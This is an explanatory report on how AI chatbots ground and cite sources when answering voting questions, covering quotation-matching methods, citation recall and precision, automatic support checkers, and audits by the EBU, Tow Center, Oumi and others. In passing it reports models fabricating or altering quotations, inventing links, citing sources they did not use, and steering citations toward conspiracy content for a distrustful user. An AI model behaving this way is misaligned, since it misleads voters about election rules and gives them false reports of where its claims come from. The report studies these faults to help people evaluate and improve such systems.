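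When the explanation was missing, GPT-5.4 always declined to state a position. Responses from Claude and Qwen usually included a notice that the information was missing, then gave an answer from training anyway. These answers lowered their benchmark scores, although 93% of Claude's and 79% of Qwen's matched the party's real position. A voter might prefer an answer with a warning to no answer. But the elections were close to the end of both models' training data, and an answer from training would be wrong if the party later changed its position.

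When the text was vague, only 61% of replies told the user that it was unclear, and about a quarter added claims that it didn't support. A reply that said "I have no information" would give the user more reason to be careful than one that turned a vague promise into a definite policy.

When passages conflicted, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often adopted whichever came first in the German tests, though not in the Dutch ones. Claude mentioned both passages but didn't fully describe either. An election office can create a similar conflict by leaving its 2024 deadline online beside the one for 2026. The dates on the pages should make the conflict easier to resolve, but if the model simply takes the first passage, the voter gets whichever deadline ranks higher in the search results.

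When Qwen received no explanation, it scored 28 points lower for the left-wing party Die Linke than for the other German parties, because it more often answered from its training data. The models also tended to soften parties' language, GPT-5.4 most of all, so a reply could state a party's position correctly but more mildly than the party did.

The Dutch tests produced higher scores but the same order of difficulty. Peters and colleagues didn't have people check the judging models' verdicts, and they counted a minor unsupported detail as heavily as an invented policy. They also didn't tell the answering models to use only the supplied text, which might make a chatbot answer from its training less often.

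### When the user's history changes the sources

A chatbot that searches the open web can choose different pages depending on who is asking. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) tested whether the facts a chatbot stores about a user, called memories, change which sources it cites. The test used TRACE, software that lets researchers change one part of an AI system while keeping the rest the same.

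Three OpenAI models and three Anthropic models answered five questions about the 2026 midterms, such as whether fraud was likely to play a role. For each question, the search tool always returned the same ten articles, all of which the models could open and read: three from left-leaning publishers, three from the centre, three from the right, and one containing a false claim or conspiracy theory. Only the stored memory changed, which was at most two sentences long. Ten repetitions of each combination produced 3,000 answers.

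A memory that the user liked to read a certain publisher had the largest effect. It raised the chance that the publisher appeared among the first three citations by 33 percentage points for left-leaning and centrist publishers, and by 39 points for right-leaning ones. A memory that the user kept a houseplant had no detectable effect, so the increase came from the memory's content, not just its presence.

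Identifying the user as a Republican moved the first three citations to the right. The shift was about as large as replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. Identifying the user as a Democrat moved them to the left by a smaller amount, which could have been due to chance. The citations already leaned left without any memory, so they may have had less room to move further in that direction.

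Hagar also tested the effect of giving models a memory that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the election's integrity. The memory raised the share of answers that cited the false or conspiratorial article by an average of 6.3 percentage points. Most of the increase came from Claude Opus 5.5, which cited the article in 24% of answers without the memory and 54% with it. Claude Fable 5.1's share rose from 6% to 20%, which could have been due to chance, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's fell slightly. The three OpenAI models never cited the article. A model can cite an article to refute it, so these figures don't measure how many answers repeated the false claim.

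The experiment measured citations, not whether the answers were true. None of the questions were about a deadline or a polling place, and the models ran in research software, without the instructions and filters of the public apps. The experiment is still a good reason to be careful with audits that use new accounts, because a voter with a long chat history may get different sources for the same question. This problem should be smaller for a chatbot like VIOLETS, which can retrieve only official pages.

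### What grounding fixes and what it leaves

Grounding a chatbot in official sources helps most when it would otherwise invent facts or miss recent changes, because the benchmark results suggest that models usually relay information accurately from a clear page. Grounding helps less when the page is vague or the search returns nothing useful. In those cases, developers need the chatbot to decline to answer or refer the voter to someone else.

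Outdated pages still lead to outdated answers, and making a model follow its documents more closely could even make this worse.

The evidence on incomplete answers is mixed. BallotBot helped people find details deep in an official document, but the questions named those details. Voters who ask broad questions, such as how to vote by post in Utah, may still get answers that leave out an exception.

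Grounding also doesn't stop a model from drawing a false conclusion from a genuine source. A voter who followed a source link from Wahl.Chat's answer on heating could have reached a real FDP document and taken it as confirmation. Someone would have to compare the answer with the passage itself to catch the error.

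## How can a quotation or citation be checked against its source?

A citation can fail because the page doesn't exist, the quoted words aren't on it, the passage doesn't support the statement, or the page is unofficial or out of date. Simple software can check for the first two faults. Checking whether a passage supports a statement takes a language model, and on the main benchmark the best automatic checkers still misjudge about one statement in five. Comparing an answer with an outdated source won't reveal that the source is outdated, because the two agree.

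It makes sense to run the tests in this order:

1. Does the cited page exist?
2. If the answer quotes the page, do the quoted words appear there?
3. Does the passage support the statement?
4. Does the page come from an office responsible for the matter, and does it apply to the coming election?

### Finding the page

Software can check a link by requesting the page and reading the status code that the web server returns. A code of 200 means the server delivered a page, and 404 means it found none. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) used only this check to decide whether links worked. The check can pass a broken link, because some websites return 200 with a page that reads "not found". It can also reject a page that any voter can open, because some websites block automated requests.

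A reference without a link, such as the title of an act or report, is harder to check. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes an automatic lookup that agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample. One reason was that the software couldn't distinguish a nonexistent work from one missing from its databases.

Asking a language model to check references instead can be even worse. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models with online search on 100 references, half of them invalid. Their accuracy averaged 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The 13 tools in *HALLMARK* (2026) wrongly flagged between 4% and 70% of genuine references. These tests used academic references, whereas chatbots' election answers mostly cite web pages, which are easier to look up.

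### Matching a quotation

The simplest quotation check searches the page for the exact quoted text. This fails over trivial differences, such as a line break or a curly quotation mark where the page has a straight one. The software therefore first normalises the quotation and the page by putting everything in lower case, using one style of quotation mark and dash, and replacing every run of spaces and line breaks with a single space.

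In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer medical questions with quotations from clinical guidelines. Only 45% of the quotations from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, matched the source exactly. Another 24% matched after normalising, but nearly a third still did not match. Normalising made little difference for Claude Opus 5, because 99.5% of its quotations already matched exactly.

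Approximate matching goes further and accepts a quotation that is merely similar to the source. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that compares research papers, splits both texts into words and calculates

similarity = 2*M* / *T*

where *M* is the number of matching words and *T* is the total number of words in the two texts. It accepts anything above 0.6. *ChemQuests* (2025) tries an exact match first, then compares the texts character by character and accepts a similarity above 80%.

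These thresholds are too loose for voting rules. If a page reads "Ballots must arrive by 3 November" and the chatbot quotes it as "Ballots must arrive by 7 November", five of the six words match, so the similarity is 0.83 (2 × 5 / 12). Removing "not" from "Officials will not count ballots that arrive after Election Day" reverses the rule, but the similarity is 0.95 (2 × 9 / 19).

Approximate matching is still a good way to find the right passage. The software can then show the source's own words, or check that the numbers, dates and negations match exactly. McCammon (2025), in *TimeStampEval*, recommends plain text matching without a language model for verbatim quotations. For inexact ones, he used approximate matching to find a few short candidate passages and a language model to choose among them, which halved the delay and cut the cost per correct result by 87% to 96%.

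A verbatim quotation can also mislead if it leaves out a condition. Sedgwick County's *Notice of changes made to advance by mail ballot laws*, from Kansas, states that a mailed "ballot must be postmarked by Election Day" and, in the same sentence, that the county must receive it by the Friday after the election. If a chatbot quoted only the postmark requirement, the quotation would pass an exact-match check, but a voter who relied on it could mail the ballot on Election Day without knowing that it also had to arrive by Friday.

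Software can reduce the risk that a quotation leaves out a condition or exception by extending every quotation to the end of its sentence and flagging nearby words such as "unless" and "except". It should also flag any ellipsis, because the missing words may contain the condition. These checks will miss an exception that is several paragraphs away, as it might be on a page about Utah's identification digits.

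### Letting software copy the words

A developer can also prevent misquotation by having the model choose a passage and using software to make sure the user sees the exact words.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early example built at DeepMind. The model searched Google, wrote an answer and then produced a marker to begin a quotation. After the marker, the software allowed only words that continued an exact passage from one of the retrieved documents. Without this restriction, the largest model quoted exactly about 75% of the time after its first round of training.

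Human raters found that 80% of GopherCite's answers to factual questions were both plausible and supported by the quotation it gave, as were 67% of its answers to questions that called for an explanation. When the system declined to answer the third of questions it was least sure about, these figures rose to 90% and 80%. Menick and colleagues warned that a supported claim can still be false. They trusted whatever pages the search returned.

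AI companies now sell similar features to developers. Anthropic's *Citations* describes one for Claude. Software divides the developer's documents into sentences, and Claude writes an answer with pointers to the sentences it cites. The software then looks up each pointer and copies the text. Anthropic guarantees that every pointer leads to a real place in the documents. The software developer Simon Willison compares the feature to "Deterministic Quoting", a pattern Matt Yeung had described earlier, and notes that it had been difficult to build.

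Anthropic doesn't charge for the copied text as output, but the feature slightly increases the amount of input. Claude can't cite images or scanned PDFs that contain no readable text, which would rule out some county notices. The feature also doesn't ensure that every statement gets a citation. In its instructions for extracting data from documents, Anthropic tells developers to check for missing citations.

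An accurately copied quotation may not support the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quotation to 98% of its claims, but that the quotations fully supported only 37% of them. They instructed the models to provide quotations instead of using a citation feature, but a feature that copies whatever passage the model picks could also produce quotations that don't fully support the claims.

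Most of the unsupported claims included a detail that was missing from the quotation. In one answer, Claude wrote that a patient should hear about starting low-dose aspirin in the 12th week of pregnancy. The quotation recommended discussing the aspirin but didn't mention when to start it. An election answer would have the same fault if it gave a deadline of 8 p.m. on Election Day but quoted a sentence that named only the day.

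When another model searched the guideline sections that Claude had read, it found enough evidence to raise the share of Claude's claims that were supported from 37% to 85%. Without this extra search, GPT-5-mini did best, with 78% of its claims fully supported. The test conditions were favourable because the researchers had a language model generate the questions from the guidelines, so the guidelines should contain the answers.

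### Testing whether a passage supports a statement

A paraphrase has no quoted words to match, so the checker has to compare meanings. It usually starts by splitting the answer into single claims. For example, "You can post your ballot or hand it in at the county office, but it has to arrive before the polls close" contains three:

- A voter can return a postal ballot by post.
- A voter can hand in a postal ballot at the county office.
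- A postal ballot has to arrive before the polls close.

Each claim has to make sense on its own, so "it" has become "a postal ballot". A checker that reads the whole sentence may pass it because two of the three claims are right. But splitting a sentence too finely can remove a condition. "If you have moved, you must register again" is one claim, and splitting it would leave the false claim that everyone must register again.

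The software then compares each claim with the cited passage, using one of two kinds of model. An entailment model, trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled, estimates the probability that the passage implies the claim, contradicts it or does neither. A language-model judge is a general model that receives the claim, the passage and written instructions, and returns a verdict, often with a reason.

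Zhang and colleagues used a judge with four possible verdicts: fully supported, partially supported, not supported and contradicted. They ran it three times on each claim and took the majority verdict. On a sample of 70 cases, its verdicts agreed with those of two human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

A model judging a citation should rely on the passage alone, but information from its training can interfere. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, read the reasoning of models checking scientific citations and found that they tended to correct a wrong name or term silently before judging the citation. A model trained on the right registration deadline might likewise correct a wrong date before judging it.

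Judges can also mistake a source on the same topic for one that supports the claim. For example, a page about registering online is relevant to a statement about registering by post, but it may give a different deadline. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that telling relevance from support remains difficult in law, even when the checker already has the right case.

### Calculating citation recall and precision

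Once every claim or sentence has a verdict, two measures summarise the whole answer. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, define them as follows:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations / all statements that need support

citation precision = (*F* + *P*) / *N*

*F* is the number of citations that each fully support their statement, and *N* is the total number of citations. *P* is the number of citations that support part of their statement, counted only when the statement's citations fully support it together and none does alone. Every statement about the world needs support, even if it seems obvious, but the chatbot's questions to the user and remarks about itself don't.

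Here is an invented answer about postal voting, with four sentences and five citations, A to E.

| Sentence | What the cited pages contain | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| You can request a postal ballot online or by post. | A covers only online requests, and B covers only requests by post | Yes, by A and B together | A and B |
| Your request must reach the county by 27 October. | C gives this deadline, and D mentions only that requests go to the county | Yes, by C alone | C |
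| You can hand in your ballot at any polling place until the polls close. | E gives this time, but only for the county office | No | None |
| You don't need a stamp. | No citation | No | None |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so citation recall is 2/4, or 50%. C counts towards *F*, and A and B count towards *P*, so citation precision is (1 + 2)/5, or 60%. D doesn't count because C already supports the whole sentence.

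Counting claims instead of sentences raises the answer's citation recall to 67%. The first and third sentences each contain two claims, which makes six in all, and the sources support four of them. Citation recall may therefore not be comparable between a study that counts sentences and one that counts claims.

The measures are useful together because a chatbot could raise its recall by citing every page it found, but that would lower its precision. Neither measures how much harm an answer could do. The sentences about stamps and polling places lower recall equally, although the first may well be true and the second could lead a voter to take their ballot to the wrong building. An answer could also score 100% on both measures without mentioning that the voter has to sign the envelope.

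### How accurate are automatic checkers?

The main public test of support checkers is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people have labelled whether a document supports a claim. Supported claims are much more common than unsupported ones, so a checker that approved everything would have high ordinary accuracy. The benchmark uses balanced accuracy instead:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected)

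A system that approves everything then scores 50%. Progress on this test has been slow. *HalluGuard* (2025) reported 77.6% for the open model Qwen3-32B. A year later, *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reported 79.5% for a system that combines three models, level with the best published score.

Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, but they ran the test once on a fixed version and published every verdict. They also reported both kinds of error. Leung and colleagues did the same when they tested eight language-model judges on 624 citations in a long report with planted faults.

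| Checker and test | Supported claims wrongly rejected | Unsupported claims wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore, average of 11 datasets | 18% | 23% |
| GauntletScore, answers from AI search engines | 14% | 31% |
| One of GauntletScore's cheaper models alone, average of 11 datasets | 11% | 33% |
| Eight judges, from Leung and colleagues | 18% to 47% | Near 0% to about 14% of planted errors, depending on the kind |

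The claims in the second row most resemble those of election chatbots, because they came from AI products that searched the web and cited their sources. GauntletScore accepted nearly a third of the unsupported claims.

By contrast, the judges that Leung and colleagues tested caught almost all the planted errors but rejected many good citations. Some of this difference probably comes from the tests. A planted negation or a page on the wrong subject is easier to spot than a chatbot's own small overstatement. The sources also supported only 18% of the claims in the report that Leung and colleagues used, far fewer than in most real answers.

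The study of scientific citations by Liu, Zhou and colleagues suggests the same. Eight models separated correct from incorrect citations with about 94% to 98% accuracy, but most of the errors had been planted, and nearly half of the incorrect citations had no supporting evidence, which is the easiest fault to detect. The models were poor at naming subtler faults, though a checker can still reject a citation without naming its fault correctly. For passages that supported only part of a claim, their F1 scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.43. This score combines the share of such faults that a model found with the share of its flags that were right, and a perfect score is 1.

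Human graders also struggle to judge when a source only partly supports a claim. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared human graders with the model GPT-4o and found that they disagreed mostly on cases of partial support. A second person who reviewed the disagreements agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the first person. Some errors attributed to automatic checkers are therefore probably mistakes in the human labels.

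Even a fairly accurate checker raises many false alarms when most citations are good. Suppose that sources support 900 of a chatbot's 1,000 statements, and that the checker has GauntletScore's average error rates. It would reject about 163 of the 900 supported statements and 77 of the 100 unsupported ones, so roughly two thirds of its 240 rejections would be mistakes. But only 23 of the 760 statements it accepted would lack support, or 3%, down from 10% before the check.

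That is probably a good tradeoff for a question about a registration deadline, since a wrong date does more harm than an unnecessary referral. But a chatbot that deleted every rejected sentence might also do harm, because a deleted sentence could contain an exception the voter needed.

### Cost and delay

A more expensive checker isn't necessarily better. Among the eight checkers that Leung and colleagues compared, the most expensive cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but the test couldn't distinguish any of them on factual support. GPT-5-mini, the third cheapest, was the best at judging whether a source was relevant.

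Developers can also save money by sending only difficult claims to a large model. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) describes a system that passes a claim from a cheap checker to a leading language model when the checker's confidence is low. The two have about the same overall accuracy but make different errors, so checking a claim with both can help.

GauntletScore works similarly. When both of its cheaper models gave high confidence that a source supported a claim, Hobbs and Hinson accepted that result, which was right 98.7% of the time. This settled only a fifth of the claims, and nearly all the others had to go to the slower third model.

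Delay matters more in a chatbot than in an audit. An answer with six claims needs at least six checks, or 18 if three models each check every claim. Many of these can run at once, but none can start until the chatbot has written the claim. The developer has to either hold the answer back until the checks finish or show it immediately and risk correcting a wrong deadline after the voter has left.

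### Whether the model used the source it cites

A model can answer from its training and afterwards add a link to a source that supports the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They found that for up to 57% of citations, the model hadn't really used the source.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model answered a question from five passages and cited one for each sentence. The researchers copied four words from one sentence of its answer into a passage the model hadn't cited for that sentence, then asked the question again.

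In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still there.

On two of the three datasets based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven moved to the altered passage. The rate was one in eleven on the third and one in 34 on a set of ordinary web pages. Khan and Bhuyan describe the citations that moved as unfaithful, but the test shows how easily matching words can attract a citation. It doesn't directly measure how many citations in unaltered answers point to sources the model didn't use.

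For a voter, whether the linked page supports the answer matters more than whether the model used it. If the page gives the deadline, the voter can confirm it there, wherever the model got it. Developers also need to know whether the model used the page, because an answer drawn from training data won't reflect later changes the election office makes. They can test this by changing the date in the supplied page and checking whether the answer changes with it.

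### An official page with an old rule

Ohio used to count mailed ballots that arrived up to four days after an election. A new law ended this grace period starting in 2026, according to the Dayton Daily News article *2026 brings changes for mail-in ballot deadline in Ohio elections*. Ballots must now reach the county board of elections before the polls close on Election Day, according to *2026 Voter Information*, a notice from Fayette County.

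Suppose another Ohio county has left its 2024 page online. In late October 2026, a voter asks a chatbot whether a ballot mailed the day before the election will count. The chatbot says the ballot will count if it arrives within four days after the election, and quotes the county's page: "We count mailed ballots that arrive up to four days after the election."

The answer passes all three tests, but it relies on an outdated sentence, and a ballot that arrived on Thursday 5 November 2026 would be two days too late. The link works, the quoted words match the page exactly, and they support the statement. Citation recall and precision are both 100%. A design that copies quotations would reproduce the same outdated sentence. Changing the page would change the answer, so the model is using its source.

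Only the fourth test can catch this error. The first part of that test is simple because software can use a list of official addresses, as VIOLETS does, and this page would pass. The software must then determine whether the rule still applies, and the page may not contain enough information to tell.

Dates on official pages don't reliably show whether the information is current. The *News and Updates* page of Talbot County, Maryland, includes a May 2026 notice about replacement ballots but lists May 2024 as its last-modified date. A filter based on that date would discard current information. The Sedgwick County notice gives no year.

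A page from the right year can still be about the wrong election. Shawnee County's *2026 Vote*, also from Kansas, explains that a court order extended the deadline for returning ballots by mail. That page was for the 4 August election, so it can't be used to confirm the deadline for November. In late October, *Election rules explained with attempt to help ballot confusion in Wyandotte County* (Henderson, 2026) reported that voters in another Kansas county were confused about when mailed ballots had to arrive.

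A better check compares the answer with a second official source, preferably a recently reviewed database record for that election. In the Ohio example, the record would list Election Day as the deadline, and the software could block or replace the answer. If the record is missing, or two current official sources conflict, the chatbot should say so and refer the voter to the county board.

The second source should be independent of the first, because an office can repeat its own mistake or make a new one on a different channel. In October 2026, an automated phone line at the Maricopa County recorder's office in Arizona gave callers the wrong date for Election Day, according to *Maricopa County election phone line had wrong election date* (Murray, 2026).

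## How often do cited sources fail to support the answer?

Chatbots often cite pages that don't fully support their answers. In a 2023 study of four AI search engines, the cited pages fully supported only about half of the sentences. In a 2026 study of Google's AI summaries, the cited pages supported two thirds of the claims. Most research of this kind uses news or general questions, and few studies have checked the citations in election answers. One study that checked them found broken links or misleading citations in about a third of the answers, but its questions were about conspiracy theories rather than how to vote.

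### The first AI search engines

Liu and colleagues defined citation recall and precision and also measured both. In February and March 2023, they asked each of four products 1,450 general questions, including past Google searches, Reddit posts and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. They left out ChatGPT and Google's Bard, which didn't yet cite sources within their answers. Thirty-four paid annotators compared the answers with the cited pages and rated how useful each answer seemed.

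| Product | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

YouChat pulls the average recall down a long way. The other three products average 65%.

Recall was also higher for past Google searches that had a short answer on Wikipedia (63%) than for the essay questions (44%). Liu and colleagues suspect that when a search finds no page with a direct answer, the model writes statements that no source supports. A question about a registration deadline is more like those Google searches, if the election office has published the date.

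The products with the least precise citations received the highest ratings for usefulness. The correlation was −0.96, but it is based on only four products whose ratings were close together. The researchers plausibly attribute it to how closely the products followed the wording of their sources. Bing Chat followed it most closely, which made its citations precise but sometimes left the question unanswered. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied accurate statements about biological evolution.

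### Links that lead nowhere or to a copy

A citation doesn't help a voter if the link doesn't open. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, tested eight AI search tools for *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025. The researchers copied an excerpt from each of 200 news articles by 20 publishers and asked every tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts that brought up the original article in the first three results of an ordinary Google search.

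The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its answers.

More than half of the answers from Gemini and Grok 3 contained invented or broken web addresses. For Grok 3, 154 of the 200 test queries produced links to error pages. Grok often invented the address even when it had identified the article correctly.

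Other links led to copies of the article. USA Today blocks ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited a copy of a USA Today article on Yahoo News. Perplexity Pro cited republished versions of three of the ten Texas Tribune articles, despite Perplexity's partnership with the Tribune. A copy deprives the publisher of a visit, but it may support the statement as well as the original does.

The researchers supplied the text and asked where it came from, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how often citations fail to support an answer. When a voter asks a question, the chatbot chooses the page. The broken links are more relevant to voters because every citation needs a working address. But the researchers ran the tests in February 2025 and tried each query only once.

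### Sourcing faults and altered quotations

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC studied how AI assistants answer ordinary news questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Trump starting a trade war?" For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, and their journalists graded 2,709 answers.

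The journalists found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. These included statements that the cited source didn't support, missing sources, and false or uncheckable claims about where information came from. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The three assistants other than Gemini averaged about 18%.

One ChatGPT answer named Pope Francis as the current pope weeks after his death and cited the Wikipedia page about Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, as its source.

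The wording of the questions may have raised the rate of sourcing problems. Each question began by asking the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which could lead it to credit the broadcaster even when it had found nothing suitable. In one answer, Gemini attributed information to Radio France but linked to a video from The Telegraph, a British newspaper. Voters probably don't often ask for a particular source.

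The journalists also checked quotations. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had significant problems with the quotation's accuracy, ranging from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini.

A Perplexity answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham contained two invented quotations and one altered one. The union's leader had said that members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts", which Perplexity changed to "drastic pay reductions" but left in quotation marks. This kept the meaning, but Perplexity changed the meaning of a European Parliament statement. The Parliament had said that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation", and Perplexity's version was that Türkiye's criteria "remain unmet".

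Searching the source for the exact words would catch all of these. It would miss a ChatGPT answer that quoted a Ukrainian minister's description of a minerals deal but attributed it to President Zelensky.

The BBC had run a similar test about six months earlier. In the BBC's own results, Copilot's rate of significant sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10% between the two rounds, while Gemini's stayed at about 47%. The comparison is rough because the methods changed slightly and the first round used paid versions of some products.

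### How a correct answer can lack support

The New York Times asked the AI startup Oumi to test Google's AI Overviews on SimpleQA's difficult factual questions. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Times article reprinted in the Miami Herald, reports the results of 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model.

| | Gemini 2, October | Gemini 3, February |
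|---|---|---|
| Answers that were correct | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers that the sources didn't fully support | 37% | 56% |
| Answers that were correct and fully supported | about 54% | 39% |

The 54% is 0.85 × 0.63, and Oumi reports the 39% directly. So in February, about half of all answers were correct but not fully supported, while 9% were wrong.

The gap can be this large because the two grades cover different amounts of text. An answer counts as correct if it gets the requested fact right, but it counts as fully supported only if the sources support everything in it. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a Maryland voter that the registration deadline is 13 October and adds that the county office closes at 5 p.m. If the linked page gives only the deadline, the answer is correct but not fully supported, even if the closing time is right.

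Longer answers are less likely to have every claim supported by their sources. Oumi found that the cited text supported 67% of claims. If each claim independently had a 67% chance of being supported, the sources would fully support 45% of answers with two claims (0.67²) and 30% of answers with three (0.67³).

The fact a voter asked for can also lack support. For example, a model may give a deadline it learned in training and link to a page where the voter can't confirm it.

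Oumi's method probably overstates how often a reader would find that the cited sources don't support the answer. Google's links usually point to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi compared the answer only with those passages, the page titles and the web addresses. If the supporting sentence was further down the page, Oumi counted the claim as unsupported, although a voter could have found it by scrolling. Oumi also left out answers whose cited passages it couldn't locate.

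Oumi also used its own AI model, HallOumi++, to judge support, which adds uncertainty. In a hand-checked sample of 25 correct answers, the company found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. The best checkers are wrong about one time in five on the main public benchmark, and 25 answers are too few to establish that HallOumi++ is so much more accurate.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't reflect what people search for. Mistakes in its reference answers could distort the accuracy figures, but they matter less for measuring whether cited sources support the answers, because HallOumi++ checked claims only against the cited text. The objection about real searches is stronger, because obscure trivia questions may lead Google to weaker sources than a search for a state's registration deadline would.

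It isn't clear why support fell while accuracy rose. Oumi suggests that newer models, which reason at length before answering, may hallucinate more. Gemini 3 may also have learned more of the answers in training and relied less on the pages it found.

An answer can also cite several sources that don't settle a simple fact. An AI Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in May 1986. Of the three sources cited, a Facebook page gave no opening date, a travel blog was imprecise, and Wikipedia gave both years. In another case, Google said there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to the Hall's website, which lists him as a member.

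### Do strong-looking citations hide errors?

Forum AI, the company whose audit found problems in 90% of election answers, said that the most professional-looking answers, with the "strongest-looking citations", were the most likely to contain hidden factual errors. The Star quoted the company's statement in *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* covers 12,542 answers by ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to questions about the news, including elections. Forum AI adjusted AI judges until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time, then used them to grade the answers. According to the report, Claude had the best average score for source quality, but more than 40% of its answers contained a factual error. One answer attributed two quotations to Representative Raul Grijalva, who had died months earlier. NPR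 had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva.

The other chatbots fit the pattern less well. ChatGPT made by far the fewest factual errors, but 56% of its answers cited a commercial source, such as a retailer or a consulting firm. Grok cited commercial sources even more often and made about as many errors as Claude. Across these four chatbots, source quality had no clear relationship to accuracy. To test its claim properly, Forum AI would have to compare answers with strong and weak citations from the same chatbot, but the announcement doesn't include those figures.

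Source quality also differs from support, because it depends on who published a page, not on whether the page contains the statement. An answer that misreports an NPR article can still get credit for citing NPR. The safest reading of Forum AI's finding is that a link to a reputable publisher is poor evidence that the answer is right. The election audit by de la Fuente and colleagues fits this reading, since the models that cited government pages most often weren't consistently the most accurate.

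### Citations in election answers

Election audits have mostly classified sources without checking their content. De la Fuente and colleagues sorted thousands of citations by type, and States United did the same for ChatGPT and Google. Neither reported how often the cited sources supported the answers.

De la Fuente and colleagues counted answers with no citations, which give readers no source to check. On loaded questions, such as those suggesting fraud, about 3% of the English answers had no citations, compared with one in six of the Spanish answers.

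The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, examined whether chatbots' citations worked and were relevant. Hendrix (2026) interviewed Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The researchers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and repeatedly challenged the chatbots' replies. Every chatbot disputed every theory, but one in three answers contained a factual error, one in three had broken links or misleading citations, and half had at least one of these faults.

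These figures also show how often the faults occurred together:

1/3 + 1/3 − 1/2 = 1/6

About one answer in six had both a factual error and a bad citation. Roughly half of the answers with a bad citation therefore contained a factual error, compared with roughly a quarter of the other answers. These figures are approximate because the published shares are rounded, but they suggest that a bad citation is a useful warning sign of a factual error, though not proof of one.

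Norden told Hendrix that many of the broken links led to pages of the Justice Department and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and that many were broken because the Trump administration had removed the pages. An auditor who only checks whether a link opens can't tell these once-genuine links from invented addresses, but one who also looks for an archived copy of the page could.

A citation can link to a page that supports the answer and still mislead if the information on that page is false. Wilkins reports that false voting information in the Washington Post's 3,000 AI-written voter guides usually came from other AI-generated websites. He gives no count, and he misread another figure from the same analysis, so it is hard to know how common this was.

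### What carries over from news to voting

The studies measured different faults, and only one of the results below comes from election questions.

| Study | Subject | Fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | General | Sentence not fully supported | 48.5% of sentences |
| Tow Center, Grok 3 | News | Link led to an error page | 77% of queries |
| EBU | News | Significant sourcing problem | 31% of answers |
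| EBU | News | Significant quotation problem | 12% of answers with quotations |
| Oumi, Gemini 3 | General | Claim not supported | 33% of claims |
| Hendrix on the Brennan Center | Elections | Broken link or misleading citation | About 33% of answers |

The findings on altered quotations and unsupported details probably apply to voting questions too. These errors arise when a model writes its answer, so a model that rewords a union leader's statement could also reword a voter identification rule. The rates may differ, because an election office's page often states a date or requirement more directly than a news article does.

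The findings on links apply less well to election offices' websites. News publishers often block AI crawlers, charge for access or let other websites republish their articles. Election offices want voters to read their pages and usually have no reason to do any of this, so a chatbot should be able to reach and cite the original page more easily.

Official pages aren't always stable, though, as the Brennan Center's broken links show. The pages Norden mentioned were federal, while states and counties publish most of the rules voters need, so broken links may be less common for deadlines and polling places. But a county can replace the primary's deadline with the general election's at the same web address, so a citation that supported an answer in May may not support it in October. To grade such citations fairly, auditors need to save each page when they collect the answer.

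How recently the facts changed also matters. Excluding sourcing problems, the EBU study found significant problems in 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Chatbots often combined articles from different dates when describing developing events. A voting rule that a court has just changed presents a similar difficulty.

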